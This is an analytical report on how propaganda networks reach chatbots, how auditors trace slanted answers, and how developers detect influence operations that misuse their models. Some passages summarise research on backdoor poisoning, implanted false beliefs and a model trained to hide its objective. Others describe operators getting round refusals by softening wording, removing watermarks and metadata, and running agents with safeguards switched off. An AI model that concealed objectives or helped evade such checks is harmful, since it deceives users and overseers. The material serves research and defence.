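Alyukov and colleagues attribute the chatbots' links to Pravda sites to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. They argue that if the network had influenced chatbots generally, its links should appear in answers to all sorts of questions. In their test, all 34 links appeared in answers to five narrow questions, such as whether the United States was developing biological weapons in Armenia. Three broad questions on well-covered subjects, including whether NATO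 forces fight in Ukraine, produced none.

Of the 34 answers that linked to a Pravda site, only four used the link to support the claim. Twenty warned that the claim was unverified or associated it with disinformation, and ten presented it as one side of "conflicting reports".

ChatGPT and Google's Gemini never linked to a Pravda site, yet the study's percentages imply that they gave 17 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. These answers may have come from training data, other websites or guesswork. The researchers think pure invention is unlikely because different chatbots made the same mistakes, but they did not test for it.

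A data void can explain where a chatbot repeats the network's claims, but somebody may still have intended it to repeat them. Lawfare treats data voids and grooming as separate causes, while *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes grooming as an attempt to exploit data voids. An invented event, such as a theft that never happened, also creates a void because no reliable outlet will have written about it until a fact-checker does. Alyukov and colleagues object that a network seeking out voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas the Pravda sites copy everything. This is not a strong objection, since a network that copies everything will fill obscure gaps without looking for them.

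An experiment could test how much the Pravda network's influence on chatbots depends on a lack of reliable sources and how much on the volume of its articles. Researchers could take false claims that no reliable outlet has covered, publish good fact-checks for a randomly chosen half, and see whether chatbots stop repeating the fact-checked claims. To measure the effect of volume, they could compare claims the network has repeated ten times with claims it has repeated a thousand times, with equal reliable coverage for both groups. The results would not reveal the operators' intentions.

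### Whether the claims have entered training data

Neither audit could show whether a chatbot had learned a claim in training or found it online, because the chatbots could search the web. To examine training data directly, DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. It found roughly 40,000 pages from the English-language Pravda site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The new total still equals only about 0.002% of the roughly two billion pages in one monthly release.

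A page in the archive may never reach a model, because developers filter the data first. DFRLab tested what Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model without chatbot training, had absorbed. It gave the model the opening of an article and checked whether the model continued it word for word. The model reproduced most of a 2023 RT article about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It could not reproduce articles from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from Doppelgänger's site.

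This test could not assess the Pravda network, because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab's claim that training data has "already been compromised" is therefore based on other propaganda, such as the RT article. The test can also mislead, because a model may learn a claim from many differently worded pages without memorising any of them, or may be able to recite an article but still call it false when asked.

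DFRLab also cites an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a rare trigger phrase. Getting a model to repeat a false claim about Ukraine could take far more documents, because the training data would also include thousands of accurate pages on the same subject.

Some developers have started to remove the Pravda network from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model for European languages whose developers excluded the network's sites along with other domains under EU sanctions. Filtering by domain is limited because the network keeps adding sites and copies its claims from sources that may remain in the data. The network also reaches models indirectly through Wikipedia, which developers rarely exclude. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda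 network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Wikipedia articles that cite Pravda sites.

### Newer audits

Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) report in *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, a NewsGuard audit, that by 2026 the Pravda network had grown to nearly 300 sites and had published 6.3 million articles in a year. In late April, they tested the free version of Anthropic's Claude on ten pro-Kremlin claims. Claude repeated a claim in three of 20 answers to neutral or leading prompts and in two of ten answers to malicious ones. It cited RT and three Pravda sites.

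Marchl and colleagues report that the share of Claude's answers to neutral and leading prompts that cited Russian state-affiliated sources rose sharply, from 4% in seven earlier audits to 15%. But the 15% is only three answers out of 20 (95% interval about 3% to 38%), and the claims tested differed from those in the earlier audits, so the size of the increase is very uncertain. The rate of false answers did not clearly rise. Across all three kinds of prompt, Claude gave false answers to five of 30, compared with three of 45 in a similar audit in May 2025, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If Claude does now cite these sources more often, one possible reason is publicity about the network. Marc Faddoul of the non-profit AI Forensics told NewsGuard that news articles linking to the sites to expose them could raise the sites' position in search results.

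Other recent audits are hard to compare because they cover different claims. The German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots cited the network for two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a study of 3,000 answers from five models, which InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) summarises. About one in six answers supported or amplified claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. Another 31% used its narratives without naming their source, and 52% refuted them.

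That foundation is not part of the Pravda network, so the Demos result shows that the problem extends beyond one group of websites. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that in a broader test in January 2026, eleven chatbots repeated false claims of all kinds more than 28% of the time. Russian propaganda may therefore succeed largely because chatbots handle false claims poorly in general.

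### Objectives and beliefs placed in training

A developer, or someone who tampers with the training data, can also build a slant into the model itself. Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective without knowing what it was. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models. It learned about these supposed errors from invented documents. One such error was a preference for recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it did not belong. The researchers also trained it not to admit the objective.

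Four teams then investigated. Three found the objective by searching the training data, analysing the model's internal workings and provoking revealing answers. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and failed. An outsider who suspects ChatGPT or Grok has the same limited access. The successful teams also knew that there was something to find, and the training data contained documents that described the errors. A careful adversary would deny investigators both advantages.

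Hidden false beliefs are closer to what propagandists would want to plant. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to plant 24 false facts in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, normally one at a time, and compared ways of doing so. In one version, they described the fact in a persuasive system prompt. In another, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that supported the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

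Both methods affected more than direct answers. A model that believed cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the wrong temperature when writing software for an oven. When the researchers told the model to answer from first principles, or had another model argue with it for four rounds, it often abandoned beliefs from the system prompt but kept most beliefs from training. Absurd claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, were less robust even after training. In a test on another model, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

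This gives an auditor a way to distinguish an instruction from a trained belief, but the most plausible false beliefs would be the hardest to find. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every invented event set after the model's training data ended. Many propaganda stories similarly describe a recent event that could have happened.

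Carelessly implanted facts are easier to expose. Models trained without precautions tended to mention the false fact in answers to unrelated questions, much as Grok had brought up South Africa. An auditor can look for this by asking open questions, such as which of the model's beliefs would most surprise an expert, and checking whether the same odd claim recurs. But Slocum and colleagues got their models to do this less often by marking the invented documents with a tag and mixing in ordinary web pages, and an adversary could do the same. An adversary could also spread a slant over hundreds of small, unsurprising claims.

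These experiments do not show that the Pravda network has planted beliefs in any model. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents, the same as the number of archived pages from the network, but their documents all supported one fact and made up half of the training material. The network's pages cover many subjects and are scattered among billions of others.

### Finding the cause of a slanted answer

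An auditor can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. The results below are typical, and a chatbot may have more than one problem.

| Test | Instruction in the system prompt | Learned in training | Polluted sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the subject | Slant may follow, if the instruction is broad | Slant usually disappears, unless the training was crude | Slant disappears where good sources exist |
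| Argue against the claim | Chatbot often gives way | Chatbot often holds firm | Depends on what else it finds |
| Switch web search off | Slant remains | Slant remains | Slant disappears |
| Remove the operator's prompt | Slant disappears | Slant remains | Slant remains while search is on |

The auditor should begin by repeating the question in fresh conversations, because chatbots vary their answers at random. Alyukov and colleagues measured this variation by comparing the yes-or-no scores of two runs over the same questions:

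H = (number of questions on which the two runs differ) / (number of questions)

On average, Gemini's answers to 17% of questions differed between runs in whether they supported the false claim, compared with 3% to 4% for the other chatbots. In the worst case, two Gemini runs differed on five of the 13 questions (38%). If a chatbot repeats a false claim in one answer out of ten, an auditor has to ask the question 22 times for a 90% chance of seeing the claim at least once.

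Auditors also need to control for the wording of their questions, because a chatbot may accept the premise of a leading question even if it has no information about the claim. They can invent a similar claim that nobody has published, for example that Zelensky banned some other app, and ask about it in the same words. If the chatbot confirms the invented claim just as often, agreement with the questioner or guessing is enough to explain its answers, without the network's articles.

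Next, the auditor should vary the subject and the language. *Заставляют врать о войне*, from the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал, reports on an audit in which the Policy Genome project asked six models about seven Russian narratives in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 gave correct or partly correct answers to all the questions in English and Ukrainian but supported Russian propaganda in 29% of its Russian answers. Alice, made by the Russian company Yandex, refused 86% of the English questions and repeated Kremlin narratives in 86% of its Russian answers. With seven questions per language, 86% is six answers and 29% is two, so the DeepSeek result is much less certain than the Alice result. A difference between languages could also have several causes, including separate instructions, slanted Russian text in the training data and slanted Russian search results.

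Switching off web search helps to separate these causes. If the false answer disappears, the chatbot was probably relying on something it had found; otherwise, the cause is more likely to be training or an instruction. The date of the claim also helps, because a model cannot have learned in training about a story invented after its training data ended. Without search, it can confirm such a story only by guessing or because the prompt mentions it.

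The auditor should then compare the public product with the same model without the operator's prompt, if the developer offers access to it. A slant that appears only in the product comes from something the operator has added, either the prompt or another component. Policy Genome, for example, recorded Alice writing a correct answer about the massacre of civilians in Bucha and then replacing it with a refusal, apparently because another part of the product removed the model's answer. If the slant remains without the prompt, the auditor can test earlier versions, or the base model if the developer has released it, to find the stage of training that introduced the slant.

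Auditors need to check the cited sources by hand, because a link does not prove that the chatbot got the claim from that page. When NewsGuard asked about a false report that 450 Ukrainians die each month crossing one river, Claude confirmed it and cited a Pravda site and RT. The RT article gave a figure of 45 deaths in total, which was accurate at the time. Counting citations would have treated RT as a source of the false claim, when only the Pravda site could have supplied it. Counting can also miss the network's influence, because a Wikipedia article or a VK post can carry its claims without any Pravda address appearing in the answer. Auditors therefore have to trace each claim back through its copies to the earliest version and check who published that version.

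## Tracing influence-for-hire networks from prompt to post

An outsider who traces a claim back through its copies usually gets no further than the website that first published it. If the operator wrote the text with a commercial chatbot, the chatbot's developer can trace it one step further, to the prompt. Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on the operations they find this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude. The operators included governments, state media and private firms that sold influence to clients.

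### Seventy news sites and one account

In the report's largest website network, which Anthropic labels GTG-54002, about 70 sites posed as independent local newsrooms. Each had a matching X account, and more than 250 fake X accounts commented on their stories. The sites published at least 8,913 articles, or roughly 127 per site, in about 20 languages. Anthropic traced the network to a single Claude account and to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France.

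The operator used Claude to write new articles and to rewrite ones by legitimate journalists. In every prompt, the operator asked for JSON (a format with labelled fields that software can read), HTML formatting, an exact number of characters, and three or four links to other articles on the same site. A program could therefore publish the answer without anyone editing it. The operator signed the articles with the names of invented journalists, and the X accounts spread links to them.

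Several kinds of evidence connected the sites:

| Evidence | What Anthropic found | Who else could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration dates | The operator registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 | Anyone can look up the dates |
| Hosting | The sites shared infrastructure behind a single deployment | The hosting company, and outsiders in part |
| Deployment identifier | One identifier tied the network to one account | Companies that received it from Anthropic |
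| Output format | The prompts set the same structure, lengths and links | Only Anthropic, though finished pages may look alike |
| Timing | On 11 September 2025, sites published almost identical articles on the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) within three minutes | Anyone watching the sites |
| Commenting accounts | Most dated from June and July 2025, and many had AI-generated profile photos | Anyone using X |

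Most of this evidence has innocent explanations on its own. An agency may register many domains at once for honest clients, and unrelated sites often use the same hosting company. Newspapers that take stories from the same wire service publish near-identical articles within minutes of each other. The shared deployment is stronger evidence, although a web designer could run many clients' sites from one installation. The Claude account makes that explanation unlikely, because the same customer was ordering the articles for newsrooms that claimed to be independent.

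### What the network was for

The operator often had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. It also added political angles to stories that had none, and moved stories to unrelated countries without their original context. Anthropic concludes that the network took whichever side a client was paying for, but could not confirm who the clients were.

A business that only wanted visitors might also publish articles with opposite slants, because it could earn advertising money by giving each audience the version it liked. The articles were in fact designed to raise the sites' position in search results. Opposite slants therefore don't distinguish paid persuasion from engagement optimisation.

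The coverage of the DRC is better evidence of a political purpose, because it typically supported the Congolese government on mineral deals and on Rwanda. A business that simply catered to its audiences would probably have published Rwanda's side too. In the first weeks, most of the fake personas following the network's X accounts also had ties to the DRC. Anthropic suspects that one or more clients had a stake in the conflict, but it found no evidence that a government directed the work. It also calls the focus on the DRC heavy, although the 318 articles about it were only 3.6% of the total.

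Anthropic does not say how many of the 8,913 articles contained false claims. The newsrooms and journalists were fake, but a slanted rewrite of a real article can still be accurate.

### A dashboard with a target for views

In the French case, investigators had to infer the objective from the articles, but GTG-84005, a platform aimed at Malaysian voters, had objectives built into its controls. Anthropic links it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it. The operator presented the platform as a tool against disinformation, but described it in its own documents as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

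The operator used Claude to build most of its parts. One part combined census and electoral data, including millions of voter records, to target voters in each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies on race, religion and royalty. Another ran about a thousand fake X accounts, which behaved like ordinary users for a while before joining a campaign. A fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, published rewritten Malaysian journalism under invented bylines. It also carried articles from Russian and Chinese state media without naming the source.

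A dashboard let the user set how many artificial views each target should receive. Anthropic saw a request for one million views in support of the sitting prime minister's account. The request does not show that he or his office knew about it.

The setting is direct evidence of an objective, which the auditors of TikTok and X could not obtain. But it measures apparent reach rather than spread, because artificial views don't increase the number of people who see a claim. High counts might impress real voters or lead X's ranker to show the posts more widely, but a campaign could also meet its target without reaching anyone. The dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official. Anthropic could not verify these figures, and a company that sells views has a reason to inflate them.

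The constituency targeting shows whom the operator wanted to influence. The platform's dossiers, which set out what the operator wanted those people to believe, contained invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude searched for supporting evidence and found none. It identified one dossier as political defamation and refused some requests. The operator then negotiated milder wording and carried on, which suggests it knew the allegations were unsupported.

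An operator in Bangladesh left even clearer evidence of intent. The operator used a program named "fake_news_3.py" to produce at least 300 false stories supporting the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The statement shows that the operator knew the stories were false and wanted people to believe them. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for the work.

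### Matching model outputs to public posts

OpenAI's investigators search the internet for text its models have written. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes an operation that OpenAI named Fish Food, which supplied text to the pro-Russian network Rybar and to accounts with no declared connection to it. One prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. Their view counts ranged from 57 to over 150,000.

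The first of those accounts had more than 600,000 followers and the other had 827. Since all the tweets came from one prompt, OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. Six tweets with different wording are a small test, but the conclusion is plausible.

Operators sometimes edit the text before posting it. In two other operations in the February report, they removed the em-dashes, which many readers associate with AI writing. Investigators can still find edited copies by comparing short sequences of words. One common measure of similarity is

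J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of five-word sequences in the two texts, and J is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences across the two texts. A 20-word tweet has 16 such sequences. Removing a dash between two words leaves all of them intact, so J stays at 1. Replacing one word in the middle changes five sequences, which leaves 11 shared out of 21 and lowers J to 0.52. A thorough paraphrase brings J close to zero.

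A match shows that text from the model reached a public account, but it doesn't show how. OpenAI could not establish how the Fish Food text got to the accounts that posted it, some of which also posted material from elsewhere. One operator may have controlled all the accounts, or their owners may have received the text from someone else.

Matches can also lead investigators to accounts that post no AI text. OpenAI's June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), traces cartoons and comments criticising American tariffs and technology policy to a group of ChatGPT users probably based in China. Some X accounts that reposted this material also claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI says these claims were entirely false, and none of the accounts appeared to have posted text from its models. It connected the two groups because the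 X accounts had reposted the first group's material and both groups had quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours.

OpenAI was investigating attacks on itself in this case, so readers have reason to want an independent check. X suspended the accounts on its own initiative, which lends some support to OpenAI's findings but does not confirm who ran the accounts.

In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a case in which matching was less useful. The Russian operation, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, ran a fake Latin American think tank called the Social Research Center. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of the work. The think tank's local staff wrote most of its original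 content without knowing who they were working for.

The internal reports gave investigators leads. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the reports discussed wages, hiring and dismissals, which suggested that the Russians controlled the think tank. But the operators also exaggerated. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, they asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved. Investigators therefore need outside evidence for each claimed success, even when the claim comes from a private document.

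### What the developer and the platform each see

A developer sees the prompts, uploaded documents and answers, often before anything is public. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot see an operation once it goes live, and then depends on public sources and other companies. A developer also cannot see work done with other models. In October 2025, a user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found matching hashtags and memes online, but its models did not appear to have produced them.

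A platform sees where accounts connect from, which accounts promote each other and how many users view a post, and it makes some of this public. The Iranian operation in OpenAI's October report, Bogus Bylines, invented an American freelance writer called Ervin B. Hoskins. X's public information connected his account to an app from West Asia, and Instagram's public information placed it in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). But a platform cannot read the prompts, and it sees little of what an operator does on other sites.

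Platforms and AI companies can combine what they see. Meta gave OpenAI the lead for an operation called No Bell, which published articles on African politics. Facebook's records showed that people in Russia and Ukraine managed some of the operation's pages. OpenAI saw that a user had entered instructions in Russian and said they came from a manager. It also found the user's articles on African news sites under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with Godsin's byline but no credible evidence that he existed.

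Even the combined records may not identify the client, because an agency can take payment and instructions outside both services. Finding the client may require contracts, bank records or a witness.

### How far the operations spread

Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI, devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020. It has six categories:

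1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It appears on several platforms without spreading beyond its original communities, or spreads to several communities on one platform.
3. It spreads to several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media carry it.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people, such as politicians, amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

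The ratings below come from Anthropic, OpenAI's February and June reports, and, for the October cases, Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*.

| Operation | Category | Main outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs (Chinese) | 1 | X accounts |
| GTG-54002 (French agency) | 2 | Its own news sites and X accounts |
| GTG-84005 (Malaysia) | 2 | Fake X accounts and a news site |
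| GTG-54006 (Bangladesh) | 3 | Facebook, YouTube and TikTok |
| GTG-34001 (Iranian state bodies) | 3 | Iranian messaging channels and other platforms |
| Fish Food (Russian) | Top of 3 | X and Telegram |
| Trolling Stone (defence of an alleged cult leader in Argentina) | Low 4 | Regional news sites |
| No Bell (probably Russian) | Low 4 | African news sites |
| GTG-04001 (Russian, Central African Republic) | 4 | A radio station |
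| Bogus Bylines (Iranian) | 4 for articles, 2 for comments | Small and medium news outlets |
| Dark Clark (Russian) | 5 | News media and a fake think tank |

The scale measures how far a story travels between communities and media, which can differ from how many people see it. Fish Food stayed in Category 3 even though one of its tweets had 150,000 views. Bogus Bylines reached Category 4, although its articles often drew few comments or reactions, according to Johnson.

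The companies also have to decide what counts as a breakout. Much of the evidence for the Central African rating comes from daily broadcasts on Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had created and funded, according to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. The operation did not have to persuade an independent editor to get a story onto that station, although local news outlets also carried the material. Anthropic rated the Bangladeshi operation a 3 because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, but it found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. It rated the Malaysian platform a 2 for a similar pattern, so a difference of one category between two cases means little.

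### Whether the operations changed opinions

Most of the content Anthropic found attracted little or no real engagement. The posts OpenAI could find from the Chinese campaign against Takaichi did no better. None of the YouTube videos had more than four views, and the most viewed meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. If each article on the French agency's 70 sites had ten real readers, all the articles together would have been read fewer times than Fish Food's most popular tweet was viewed.

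The operations that reached more people used outlets that already had an audience. Anthropic found that content reached furthest when state media broadcast it on radio or television. In the October cases, OpenAI found that placing stories in established outlets reached more people than using fake social media accounts. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* (2026) notes that not all of the placed material came from OpenAI's models. AI may have helped with the writing, but access to editors, broadcasters and local staff mattered more.

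The cases are also a selected sample. Anthropic chose its most notable ones, so operations with little reach may be even more common than its report suggests. But a successful operator that uses only models running on its own computers would probably not appear in either company's reports. The finding that most operations fail therefore applies to those that developers catch.

Dark Clark shows how a false story can affect public debate without a large network of fake accounts. Its operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera is a hero to some Ukrainian nationalists, but many Poles revile him because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish report on it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament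 suggested an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

The politician's response explains the Category 5 rating, but it does not show that anyone changed their view of Ukraine. He was on the far right before the story and may already have held the same opinion. To measure an effect on the public, researchers would need to survey people who saw the story and comparable people who did not, ideally before the operators' role became known. The developers' reports contain no such measurement.

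Hackenburg and colleagues found that a short AI-written message can shift opinions, so a network's posts could plausibly have some effect on readers. But the study's participants were paid to read the message, and someone scrolling past a tweet may not take it in.

An operation can also do damage without changing many opinions. The Bolivian government had to issue a denial after Dark Clark released a fake recording about plans to cut off water to La Paz. Articles with hardly any readers may influence search results and the chatbots that rely on them, as researchers fear in the case of the Pravda network.

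### Watermarks in text

Investigators could trace AI text more easily if the model marked it during generation. SynthID-Text, a statistical watermark that Google DeepMind developed for Gemini, marks text through the choice of words. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from candidates with different probabilities. SynthID-Text uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate a score that looks random. It then draws several candidates and picks the next token by a knockout tournament, in which the higher score wins each match. A detector with the key can recompute the scores and check whether their average is higher than expected by chance.

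A simplified version with one match per token shows what the detector needs. Suppose each score is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so unmarked text averages 0.5. If the two drawn candidates are different, the winner has a score of 1 unless both scores are 0, which gives an average of 0.75. If both draws produce the same token, the tournament has no effect and the average stays at 0.5. With c as the chance of drawing the same token twice, the expected score g and the strength of the evidence z after n tokens are

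E[g] = 0.75 − 0.25c

z = 2(ḡ − 0.5)√n

Here ḡ is the average score in the text. A detector that requires z = 3 will wrongly flag about one unmarked text in 740. If c is 0.5, the expected average is 0.625 and the detector needs about 144 tokens. A 40-token tweet would typically reach only z = 1.6. If the wording is so predictable that c is 0.9, the detector needs 3,600 tokens. The real system plays many rounds per token and can work with less text, but it too has more difficulty with short or predictable passages.

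Paraphrasing weakens the mark because it changes both the tokens and the context that determines their scores. Suppose each score depends on a token and the four before it, and an editor leaves each token unchanged with a probability of 80%. All five are unchanged only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time, so detection needs about 1,340 tokens instead of 144. An operator can go further and have another model rewrite the whole text, much as the French agency had Claude rewrite other people's journalism.

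A developer can't enforce a watermark of this kind on an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, because whoever runs the model controls how it chooses tokens and can switch the watermark off. The Chinese user's progress reports mentioned locally run models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. An operator who runs such models locally would leave no watermark in the text and no prompts in an American company's records.

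### Signed records and the EU's marking duty

C2PA, a technical standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, specifies how to attach a signed record to a file. The record can name the camera or AI system that produced an image and list later edits. The software that creates the record calculates a fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check whether the file or record has changed since the signing.

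The signature on a C2PA record makes changes to the record detectable but does not keep it attached to the file. A screenshot creates a new image without the record, and many platforms strip metadata when users upload files. Copying text into a post normally leaves the file's metadata behind. Many genuine photographs have no C2PA record, so a missing one is poor evidence of deception. Anthropic found that operators also deliberately removed metadata before delivering files and asked Claude to make its writing look less automated.

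Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The marks must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition period of a few months for systems already on the market. It does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's material.

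Those who use AI to publish text informing the public about matters of public interest have a separate duty to disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A fake newsroom with invented editors could falsely claim this exception. The rules should make AI content from cooperative companies easier to recognise, but an operator who already conceals its identity has good reason to remove the marks too.

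Even a mark that nobody could remove would only show where a text came from. OpenAI's June report describes another group of accounts that posted AI-generated comments blaming data centres for rising electricity prices, alongside links to legitimate news stories. The people behind the accounts posed as Americans, but this does not make the claim about prices false. According to OpenAI, the posts about stolen ChatGPT data were false, but its models did not appear to have written them. A detector for OpenAI's text would have flagged the comments about electricity and missed the false claims about the data.

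## Coordinated AI agents in the field and in simulation

In September 2026, the New York Times reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had built agents on Chinese open-weight models and let them run fake accounts with little human help. When operators run such models themselves, OpenAI and Anthropic don't receive the prompts, so investigators have to rely mostly on how the accounts behave.

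### The campaigns reported in September 2026

An agent is a program that uses a language model to operate software and complete tasks on its own. According to the newspaper's story, which The Indian Express republished, hundreds of agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events. In most cases, the operators had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent this. The story relies on security researchers and anonymous US officials, who attributed the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to state-backed groups and two Israeli campaigns to private companies. News' *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) adds that the campaigns were relatively crude.

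A named source supports part of what the officials said about Iran. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, describes a network of 31 Instagram and four Facebook accounts run from Iran. Its operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities, managed meme accounts, tagged journalists and politicians, and posted anti-Republican content. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The officials described the same tactics and nearly 80,000 followers, so this is probably the same network, although neither Meta nor the newspaper says so.

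If it is the same network, Meta's report does little to confirm that agents ran it. Meta says that AI generated some of the content but does not mention agents, and it links the network to "actors in Iran" without mentioning the state. A few people could also run 35 accounts by hand. The officials may have had intelligence that Meta lacked, or may have counted accounts on other platforms. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that engagement was "meaningful but limited" and that no politician or news organisation had accepted the network's offers to collaborate, according to Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026).

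Much less is public about the Chinese campaign. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, officials said China had tested the same methods. Meta's August report contains no Chinese case. Without a known target, topic or number of accounts, outsiders cannot assess the claim that the Chinese state was behind the campaign.

### IntelEye's denial

The officials traced one Israeli campaign to IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group. Its accounts commented on the coming Israeli election, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some opposing him. IntelEye admits running accounts but denies running an influence campaign. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), co-founder Maor Sellek said the work was defensive research into how people could misuse models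 with weak safeguards. He said IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek, but only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement, without much success.

If IntelEye bought its accounts, its agents did not handle every stage of the campaign, contrary to what the officials' general description suggests. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, Sellek also said that the model had chosen its own topics and wording, and that the company should have told the platforms about the experiment. A Meta spokesperson called the activity an apparent coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts on several platforms, and said that Meta's automatic systems had removed most of the accounts.

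The mixture of posts for and against Netanyahu could have come from a research experiment or from a company paid to stir up arguments, so it does not show who is right. If the model did choose the topics, nobody at IntelEye picked a belief to spread, and the agents' task was closer to engagement optimisation than to belief optimisation. A research plan written before the accounts went live would support Sellek's explanation, while a contract with a political client would be strong evidence against it.

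Meta's report describes another Israeli network, which Meta considers an influence-for-hire business. The operators ran 1,044 Instagram accounts and 215 Facebook accounts. Some accounts posed as local news sources or activists. Clusters of automated accounts used an AI company's API to write comments that fitted each post and made the main accounts look popular. The network's targets included France, Togo and Iran but not Israel, so it does not match the IntelEye campaign. It could be the other Israeli campaign in the newspaper's story, but neither source connects the two.

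### AI swarms and the fox8 botnet

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warned about such campaigns in *Science* in 2026, calling them AI swarms. Several of them also worked on the simulator described in *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026). That paper cites the *Science* article and describes a swarm as a persistent group of coordinated agents that adapt to a platform's feedback and disguise an organised campaign as ordinary social interaction. The agents keep stable identities and share a goal, but they can write in different voices and post at different times, so a thousand accounts that repeat one slogan are not a swarm. The September reports don't show whether the accounts in those campaigns adapted to feedback, so it is unclear whether the campaigns were swarms.

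Filippo Menczer, a computer scientist at Indiana University and a co-author of the Science article, describes in Salon how his group found fox8, an early network of language-model accounts, on X in mid-2023. More than a thousand bots promoted cryptocurrency scams, talked to one another and to real users, and gained wider exposure through X's recommendation algorithm. The researchers identified the network because some bots posted ChatGPT's refusal messages, including the phrase "As an AI language model". The group's own bot detector, Botometer, could not distinguish the accounts from human ones, and detectors of AI-written text also failed.

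A simple filter would have removed most of that evidence. Suppose 1,000 bots each write 1,000 posts and one post in 1,000 is a refusal. Without a filter, the network publishes about 1,000 refusals. A filter that catches 99% of them leaves about ten, which is enough to start an investigation but exposes at most ten accounts. Investigators need another way to connect those accounts to the rest of the network. If the operator uses an open-weight model retrained never to refuse, there may be no refusals at all. For this reason, Menczer thinks many more networks like fox8 remain undetected.

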